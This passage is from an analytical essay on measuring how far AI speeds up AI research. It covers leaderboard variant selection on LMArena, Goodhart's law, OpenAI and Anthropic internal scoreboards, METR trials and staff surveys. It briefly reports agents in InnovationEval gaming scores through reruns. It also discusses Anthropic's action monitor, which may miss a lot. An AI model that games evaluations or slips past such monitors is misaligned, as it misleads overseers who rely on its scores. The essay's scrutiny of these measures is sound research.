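To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers ranked in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise, and added that any company may submit as many versions as the site has room for. The difference may well be noise, but a company that can keep the higher score benefits from noise, as the agents in InnovationEval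 did with their reruns. If the margin of about 21 points is a standard 95% interval, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 21 points too high.

The differences between versions can also be real. Two candidates for the final version of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues' simulations are less useful as evidence, because the paper in one place reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20.

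Meta entered an unreleased version of Llama 4 in LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users then found the public model did not give the lively, emoji-filled answers that had done well in the votes. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they would get.

Companies that enter more models on LMArena also collect more of its users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this by training a model several times on the same amount of data, with a larger share from LMArena each time. When the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks LMArena's ratings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little, which suggests that the model mainly learned to write answers that LMArena's voters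 like. LMArena defended such training, and The Decoder quotes it as saying that helping models fit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That is reasonable if the score is meant to show what voters prefer, but many readers took it to show which model was most capable.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's rules as of April 2026, fixes some of this. A company that enters a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If a model was tested privately, its score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. The site also keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 had dropped out of use while only 47 were officially retired. Companies may still test several versions privately and leave the scores of the versions they don't release unpublished.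 New votes should remove most of the luck from a score, but the company still benefits from knowing which version voters like.

Developers can make the same kind of selection on AI R&D benchmarks when they run the tests themselves. This is harder with RSI Bench because Scale AI runs it and counts every attempt.

### Goodhart's law and AI research

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. His version is more useful here than the usual short form of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", because it is about the link between a measure and something else. Before companies trained models on software repairs, a model that was good at them was probably good at most other programming. Heavy training on repairs weakens that link, so the score can become a worse guide to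 everything else even if it still measures software repair well.

In AI R&D, people often want to know about the very skill the developer targeted. If an agent cuts the time needed to train a language model, the saving is real whether or not its developer trained it on similar problems. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers should not be able to "buy" a high score with unlimited training data, because a test of intelligence should show how well a system handles the unfamiliar. That rule is sensible for measuring intelligence, but a company that trains an agent heavily on research problems until it does useful AI research has still automated some of that research, and its next model may arrive sooner.

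Goodhart's law matters more when people use scores on short tasks to judge whether AI can run whole projects, because short tasks are much cheaper to train on. The people Barber and Denain spoke to wanted training tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since it learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. On RSI Bench, 64 attempts at the full 12 H100-hours would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $2 an hour. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that companies spend more than this, $2,400, on computing for each training task. At the same hourly rate, 64 attempts at InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours would cost $384,000.

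Companies can therefore train on thousands of short research tasks but on very few long projects. They already have suitable material for the short tasks. Barber and Denain mention training environments based on speedruns, in which the goal is to train a small language model as fast as possible. One of the tasks in the Vals RSI Index is quite similar. Scores on short tasks will probably rise faster than the ability to run a project, even if every gain in score reflects a real skill. Someone who extrapolates from those scores would then expect automated research too early.

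Hidden tests can't prevent a company from training on the same type of task, and they require trust in whoever keeps them. Scale AI, which made RSI Bench, also builds training environments for leading model developers, and SemiAnalysis describes it as mostly absorbed by Meta. There is no sign that RSI Bench tasks have reached any developer, but outsiders can't check. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the general risks of private evaluators and uses Scale AI as an example.

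### Skills that scores understate

Scores can also be too low because nobody has trained the skill or because the test doesn't bring it out. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to write working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress on it stayed steady while progress on three other measures, mostly of programming and maths, sped up. Epoch AI suggests recent training hasn't focused on this kind of setup. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of results from before the speed-up, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

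If a score is low because companies haven't trained for the task, it can rise quickly once they do. A model that solves a task 3% of the time has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, which is enough for reinforcement learning to start working. If the model never succeeds, the training has nothing to reinforce. The difference between 0% and 3% may therefore matter more for predicting next year's scores than the difference between 40% and 43%.

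The harness can also make scores understate a model's ability. Epoch AI warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so part of any rise in scores across that date may come from the harness rather than the models. Epoch AI also says that highly specialised models may get a low ECI, which is a combined score, despite being very capable in their own field. This could apply to a model built only for AI research.

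Comparing companies' models is even harder when some companies tune to benchmarks more than others. METR has suggested that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If so, equal scores would understate what Anthropic's models can do in practice. Records of what researchers delegate to these models are one way to check this.

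## What AI companies record about their own researchers

Public benchmarks can show how well a model does research tasks, but not how much of the research it does at the company that built it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and concludes that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires direct evidence from inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a scoreboard, a set of figures that a company reports repeatedly to show how much AI contributes to its AI R&D. OpenAI published new figures in November.

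### Agent workdays and spending

In September, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent running, for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) converts this to 24.8 hours of agent activity per human workday. Both figures include the time of subagents, which an agent starts to do parts of its task. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

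By October the average at OpenAI had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That is 45.6 hours of agent work a day, which is possible because researchers run several agents at once. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four simultaneous agents. OpenAI counts nearly everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

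Jungco warns against reading 3.1 agent-workdays as three extra researchers. Suppose someone starts four agents at 6 p.m. and checks their work at 8 a.m. The agents have run for a combined 56 hours, or seven agent-workdays, whether they finished the project or spent the night repeating the same error. Better agents could lower the figure, since a model that does the same tasks twice as fast runs for half as long. OpenAI calls this runtime "effort" in both its September report and *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business, but an hour of runtime may produce very little useful work.

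OpenAI also values its researchers' use of agents at API list prices, which outside customers pay to use the models in their own software. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher's use rose from a little over $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October. For researchers at the 90th percentile, the daily value rose from about $7,000 to $23,000.

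OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than these figures. A fourfold rise in value also does not necessarily mean four times as much work. OpenAI lists several possible causes, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how models and harnesses behave. For example, if a researcher sends the same requests to a model that costs twice as much, the figure doubles.

### What the agents work on

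To see what agents do with this time, OpenAI sorted their tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share.

Token counts are a poor guide to importance, because a one-line decision to stop a failing run can matter more than a thousand pages of logs. But the small share of tokens used for planning fits OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities. It also fits most of what researchers said in interviews for the November report. The Rundown AI writes that the researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2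 Astra.

OpenAI's researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, in data that starts in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the rise. Some of the extra code may also be less valuable, as Kwa suggested.

Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report is less formal. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI's judgement of another AI's work, and people usually stop asking their colleagues for help only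 if they can get it elsewhere. However, it covers only troubleshooting.

Counts of activity can also change for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline, so the total barely changed.

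### How OpenAI counts a success

Success on delegated tasks, meaning real work that researchers hand to agents, is a closer measure of useful work than runtime or spending. OpenAI uses another AI agent as a classifier to judge whether each task succeeded. It then groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. METR, by contrast, times people doing many of its tasks.

In September OpenAI used only tasks where it found evidence of the actual outcome, and excluded those where the classifier was uncertain. It also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 have no clear outcome. The success rate after exclusions is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Tasks with unclear outcomes are probably vaguer on average, and agents tend to do worse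 on vague tasks, so the exclusions may make agents look better than they are.

The September success rates also included tasks in which a person had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. For the November report, OpenAI instead estimated how often agents succeeded without any intervention.

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March | Unassisted success, October |
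|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Joining these figures to the September series would be a mistake, because only the first method counts tasks that succeeded with help. If 40% of tasks succeed and half of those need help, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 20%.

The rate of unassisted success also depends on how closely researchers watch their agents. A researcher running one agent may step in to correct a mistake that the agent would soon have fixed by itself, and the task no longer counts as unassisted. A researcher running six has less time to step in, so the rate could rise a little just because researchers run more agents at once.

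### The automated research intern

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of having an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition doesn't specify how often a system must succeed. The longest tasks in the November comparison take a person four to eight hours, and even in October agents finished only about a third of them without help. This is consistent with the claim, because interns also get help, and a system that can do a three-day task need not succeed every time. But OpenAI's agents would be far from meeting a standard of finishing 80% of three-day tasks unassisted.

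OpenAI is probably right by its own definition, but the definition is too loose for outsiders to really test the claim. That looseness will matter more for the company's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, because people will give more weight to an announcement that OpenAI has reached it.

### When researchers delegate easier tasks

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so better models may not account for all of the rise from 23% to 46%. A change in tasks could have a large effect, because success rates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference code.

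An invented example shows how the choice of tasks could account for the whole rise. Suppose researchers delegate 1,000 tasks in March and another 1,000 in October, each of which would take a person two to four hours. In both months, agents complete 60% of the clearly specified tasks and 10% of the vague ones.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Clear tasks delegated | 260 | 720 |
| Clear tasks completed (60%) | 156 | 432 |
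| Vague tasks delegated | 740 | 280 |
| Vague tasks completed (10%) | 74 | 28 |
| Overall success | 23% | 46% |

In this example, success doubles although the agents haven't improved, because the researchers have learned from experience which requests will fail and make fewer of them. This saves the researchers time, but it isn't progress in the agents' abilities. Grouping the tasks by length doesn't separate the two, since every task here is in the same group.

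The same effect can hide progress. Suppose the agents improve and now complete 80% of clear tasks and 30% of vague ones. Researchers trust them more and delegate 200 clear tasks and 800 vague ones. The agents complete 160 + 240 = 400 of the 1,000 tasks, so overall success falls from 46% to 40% even though they have become much better at both kinds.

It isn't obvious which effect was larger at OpenAI. The company reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which by itself would lower the success rate and hide some progress. But the report described all delegated work, and tasks in the two-to-four-hour group may still have become clearer.

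One solution is to hold the mix of tasks constant. In the example, applying the improved success rates to March's mix gives 0.26 × 80 + 0.74 × 30 = 43%, compared with 23% in March. OpenAI could do this with its own categories. It could get a better answer by saving a sample of tasks from March, along with the code as it was then, and giving them to each new model. That would turn part of its records into a private benchmark, though the tasks would gradually become outdated.

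### Anthropic's share of work led by Claude

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute. Anthropic published it days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company described its methods in detail so that other developers could take the same measurements.

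The first measurement is an index of how far Claude has automated Anthropic's research. It uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" a task when it reaches level 4, which means it does most of the work under supervision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the main steps in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
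2. It arranged them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how people do each kind of task and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model gave each one a level on the scale.

Anthropic then weights the tasks by human working time. On this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaborates" or higher, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. In one example of Claude leading, it finds out why a data pipeline has broken, repairs and tests it, and asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

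The weights stop a large number of tiny tasks from dominating the index, but updating them can make the index fall when automation succeeds. Suppose a team spends 50 hours a week on coding, 30 on analysis and 20 on planning, and Claude comes to lead the coding. The index is then 50%. People soon need only 10 hours for coding, so the team's total drops to 60 hours. If Anthropic updates the weights to match, coding is only 17% of the work and the index falls to 17%. If it keeps the old weights, the index stays at 50% but no longer reflects how the team spends its time. Anyone comparing the index over several years will need to know which weights Anthropic used.

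The index counts only tasks that have passed the threshold between collaborating and leading, and many may have been just below it in February. The rise from under 1% to 26% therefore doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful in six months. Reporting the share of tasks at every level for both months would give a fuller picture.

With Claude as the rater, Anthropic can cover thousands of tasks, but both Claude models may make the same mistakes. They might also overrate AI's contribution, because an agent leaves a complete log of its work while a researcher who solves the hard part of a problem over lunch may leave no record. Anthropic could check for this by asking staff to rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It would also need to use the same rater for old and new records, since a newer Claude might rate the same work differently.

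A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, raises the more basic objection that the fraction of work AI does fails to reflect how AI changes which work a company chooses to do. A team that asks Claude for fifty charts it would once have skipped has increased AI's share of its work, but it may not reach its conclusions any sooner.

Anthropic's figures on oversight are also hard to interpret alone. IT之家 reports that in August an automatic monitor checked more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. A second system reviews actions after they happen, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week and sending around 50 of them to people.

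Compute is easier to verify, but safety's share of it also doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety research, which Anthropic notes usually needs less compute than training a leading model. OpenAI instead estimates how many workweeks its researchers direct towards each area. EconoTimes reports that the figure for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. OpenAI connects the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

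### Why the companies' figures can't be compared

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI has automated more of its research.

| | OpenAI's success rate | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Work included | Tasks that researchers delegated | A sample of all model-development work |
| What counts | The agent finishes without help | Claude does most of the task under supervision |
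| Who judges | An AI classifier, from each task's outcome | Claude, for each kind of task |
| Use of human time | To group tasks by length | To weight tasks |

A company can automate far more of its research than another and still have a lower success rate. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 hours of research work. At the first, researchers delegate only the easiest 100 hours to agents, which complete 90% of it without help. At the second, researchers delegate 800 hours, and agents complete 40% of that without help and do most of the rest under supervision. The first company scores 90% by OpenAI's method and at most 10% by Anthropic's, while the second scores 40% by OpenAI's method and up to 80% by Anthropic's.

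Google has also released data on how its models handle real work inside the company, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Based on Naam's ratios, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 12 minutes at OpenAI. These figures aren't directly comparable because they depend on what each company's staff choose to delegate, how well they know their own code, and how the company estimates human time, so a three-minute difference is far too small to rank the companies.

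More access would help, but it would leave some questions open. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could at least check whether the company calculates its index the same way each time. Naam argues that Anthropic should also publish data as detailed as OpenAI's, given that it expects AI to double its pace of progress soon.

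### Do company records contradict METR's trend?

Naam thinks the records from OpenAI and Google show that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. Many of these forecasts extend METR's time-horizon trend. Naam predicts each company's METR horizon from its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then compares it with the horizon in the company's own records. At 80% success, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

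Naam gets larger ratios by using the predicted horizon for the leading edge of AI as a whole. The prediction for September 1 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The 12 minutes and nine minutes above come from these ratios. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict, so the gap is widening.

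The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. METR's formula needs only two points to give a curve, and the middles of OpenAI's two groups, on the doubling scale that METR uses, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Fitting a curve to each month's pair of success rates gives these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

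The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is a rough estimate because OpenAI's success rates for these groups are all below 50% and the curve has to be extrapolated a long way to reach 80%. The table also shows that estimated growth depends heavily on the success rate used. The 80% horizon hardly changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is slightly slower than METR's January estimate of a 131-day doubling time since 2023. Changes in delegation could have distorted either figure.

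Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that ECI might not be the ideal measure for such a comparison. Converting an ECI score into hours adds error, but the conversion alone seems unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 33. That is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. If so, there is good reason to distrust the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare those two companies' records with the leading edge of AI as a whole. This matters much less for the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's records with Naam's predictions for its own models.

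The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible, is more serious. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its set, but researchers will sometimes ask an agent for something nobody could do, for instance because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work. If a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of two hours on possible tasks, making 15% of tasks at every length impossible would cut those horizons to 6.6 hours and 24 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, because even a perfect agent would succeed less than 80% of the time. A modest number of impossible requests could explain much of the gap at 80% success while having much less effect at 50%.

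The two kinds of record may also base task lengths on different people. METR times people who have never seen the project, and in its small comparison, outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, OpenAI might put a ten-hour METR task at one or two hours. This difference alone could reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold.

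These explanations weaken Naam's argument that METR has mismeasured progress, but they do little to weaken the practical warning. A manager who sees an 80% horizon of several hours and hands over several hours of ordinary work will often be disappointed, whatever the cause. Evidence from outside the big developers also supports the warning. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November test in which none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its own work.

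Unassisted success may, however, be too strict a test of how much agents speed up AI research. Suppose an agent gets stuck twice on a three-hour task, and a researcher needs five minutes each time to correct it. OpenAI's November method doesn't count this as a success, but the researcher has saved nearly three hours. If the researcher also needs two hours to find the mistakes, most of that saving disappears. The published figures measure how often agents finish without help, but not how much time people spend helping them.

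## Surveys and controlled trials of time saved

The most direct way to measure uplift is to time people doing similar work with and without AI. METR did this in a 2025 randomised trial of experienced open-source developers and found that AI slowed them down. The tools have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

### The 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers and had them list 246 tasks on major open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with and without AI tools. METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools on that task. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. Random assignment prevented them from using AI only on the tasks where they expected it to help most.

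In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. According to the Complex Systems podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, predictions before the trial ranged from 24% to 40% faster, and the developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. For example, if a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, a developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% believes the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

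The interval nearly reaches zero, so the slowdown may have been very small. There is stronger evidence that the developers misjudged AI's benefit, since even a 2% slowdown would mean they overestimated it by 22 percentage points. METR wrote in May 2026 that it knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people in this way, so it is unclear whether the gap between estimated and measured benefit is as large with current agents.

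### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on time.

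METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

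METR notes that this selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But a few tasks can account for most of the time saved. Suppose AI saves a developer 90% of the time on two of ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other eight, for an average saving of 22%. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures 5%.

The public data weakly suggest this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Nobody can estimate the effect on tasks that developers never submitted.

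Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken with AI, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up materially, but that such trials are "now unreliable". Fewer people will agree to work without agents as the agents improve.

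### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Agents leave a record of every session, and METR tested whether these transcripts could replace a trial. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR estimated the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. METR estimated the time without AI by having one language model summarise each transcript and another estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the same successful output. Failed and abandoned work counted as zero.

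For example, if someone types messages in 12 ten-minute windows, the time with AI is two hours. If the judge's estimate is that the successful work would have taken eight hours by hand, the factor is 4. The seven staff members' factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on each person's real uplift. The method depends heavily on the judge, which METR checked against only 34 human estimates. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too long. When METR asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, all their answers were below the transcript-based estimates. This is a bad sign for the method, given how much the developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their own savings. Counting only windows with a typed message can also raise the factor, since half an hour spent reading an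 agent's code without typing a message is not counted.

The factor also leaves out work that people do without an agent. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours on coding that would have taken 16 hours without AI, a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings that AI doesn't shorten. The same day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 20/8 = 2.5.

Transcripts can show the effect of running several agents better than METR's trials can. Developers in those trials were meant to do one task at a time, which may have hidden some of the benefit. In the transcripts, the person with the highest time-savings factor averaged at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

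### Asking the staff

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and easy for companies to run. The table lists several surveys of AI company staff and a larger one that METR (2026) ran among technical workers between February and April 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2025 | 132 | 50% higher productivity |
| Anthropic staff, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 152% higher productivity on average |
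| Anthropic staff, on Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | About 4 times as productive |
| METR's survey | 349 | Work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable; tasks 3 times as fast |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | 101 | Would trade 40% of team headcount for agents |

The small surveys are very sensitive to single answers. Estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and removing the 700% answer would lower the average from 152% to about 115%. The LessWrong user wunan quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, in which heavy users reported a median uplift of 2x but a mean above 3x, which some very high answers must have pulled up.

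In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used an internal staff survey to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR objected to how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. Anthropic published only a summary of the survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

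The fourfold figure for Mythos is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner, but expresses doubt that the survey measured one. Redwood would prefer that a third party survey staff at several companies in the same way, and is most interested in the views of employees who understand exactly what each definition of uplift means.

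METR's survey shows how much wording can matter. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, also without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to these and a third question about value were between 1.4 and 2 times, but when METR asked about speed, the median was 3 times. Results differed noticeably even between two of the value questions that should have had nearly equivalent answers.

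The respondents may not be typical either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to take a long survey about AI. Seven respondents answered 10 times or more to at least two questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

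OpenAI asked people about a hypothetical trade rather than a multiplier. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, agents make each person 10/6 = 1.67 times as productive, which is in the same range as METR's answers about value.

The conversion assumes that everyone on the team contributes equally. A manager who imagines losing the four least productive people is giving up less than 40% of the team's output. People might also give a high answer because their team has reorganised its work around agents and would struggle at first without them, even if agents help less in the long run. The trade is also hypothetical, so respondents don't have to choose which four colleagues to lose.

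### Tasks that people do only because they are cheap

Even someone who estimates the time saved perfectly may overstate the value of AI. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says that in Anthropic's August 2025 survey, 27% of the work staff did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise have done. METR calls such work "Cadillac tasks" when it would take a long time by hand but isn't worth much.

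*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people used to do, in the value of their work, and on the tasks they do now. An invented example shows how much these can differ. Without AI, an experiment takes four hours and an interactive chart takes five, so a researcher working 40 hours a week runs ten experiments and makes no charts. With AI, an experiment takes two hours and a chart takes 15 minutes, and the researcher runs 15 experiments and makes 40 charts. The charts together are worth as much as seven more experiments.

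| Kind of uplift | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the old tasks | 40 hours / 20 hours | 2.0 |
| In value | 22 experiments / 10 experiments | 2.2 |
| On the new tasks | 260 hours / 40 hours | 6.5 |

All three answers are correct, but only the 2.2 measures how much more useful the researcher has become. Transcript-based estimates are closest to the last row, because the judge starts from what the person produced. Epoch AI treats its own AI-judged estimates of engineers' work with Codex as an upper bound, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

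Kwa (2026) tried to estimate uplift without relying on people's impressions of time saved. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, Kwa's economic models, which some colleagues at METR dispute, all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The true figure could be lower if agents write longer programs or if much of the new code is for less valuable work.

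### When everyone gets faster at once

Time saved by individual researchers can add up to a smaller gain for their company. Suppose ten researchers share a cluster that can run 100 experiments a week, and they already have more ideas than it can test. If one of them gets an agent and prepares experiments twice as fast, that person can run more of the 100, but if all ten get agents, the team still runs only 100. Each researcher could correctly report preparing experiments twice as fast, but the team would learn more only if the agents helped it choose or design better experiments.

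OpenAI drew a similar conclusion about its own activity figures in September, writing that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with them because research has many potential bottlenecks. Staff surveys have the same limitation, so an average answer of 2 times doesn't mean that the company's models are improving twice as fast.

### A trial inside an AI company

None of the company figures above comes from a randomised trial, and METR didn't run one when it assessed Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and employee surveys and interviewing about 15 employees.

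A good trial would assign whole teams to work with or without agents for several weeks at a time. Team members could then run several agents at once and change what they work on, as they normally would. METR points out that assigning people rather than tasks makes effects harder to detect and refusals to take part more damaging. A company could make effects easier to detect by having every team work both ways, in random order, and could reduce refusals by making the trial part of the job.

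The company would also need to keep each team's share of computing power constant, or the teams with agents might get ahead partly by taking chips from the others. Senior researchers who didn't know which teams had agents could then judge the value of the results. That would avoid both self-reported time and the problem of Cadillac tasks. If too many people objected to working without agents, the company could compare current agents with last year's, which would show how much the newer models add but not the total uplift.

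Lost research time alone isn't a very good reason to avoid such a trial. If OpenAI's headcount answer is right, a researcher without agents loses about 40% of their output, so taking agents away from 40 researchers for four weeks would lose 40 × 4 × 0.4 = 64 researcher-weeks of work. A large AI company can absorb that loss. Persuading staff to accept it while competing with other companies may be harder, and the company might not want to publish the result. Anthropic has redacted evidence about its acceleration because the evidence could help other developers.

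METR suggests a smaller experiment that could fit inside an ordinary survey. In its own survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay. METR proposes asking the question again and then taking AI away from some respondents for a month. Respondents would have a reason to think harder about their answers, and their employer could see how much less the people without AI got done.

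## Combined capability scores and the test for acceleration

To test whether a company's models are improving faster, not only whether its researchers are working faster, analysts combine many benchmarks into a capability index, plot each model's score against its date, and check whether the trend has steepened. METR relied partly on this method when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

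### How many benchmarks become one number

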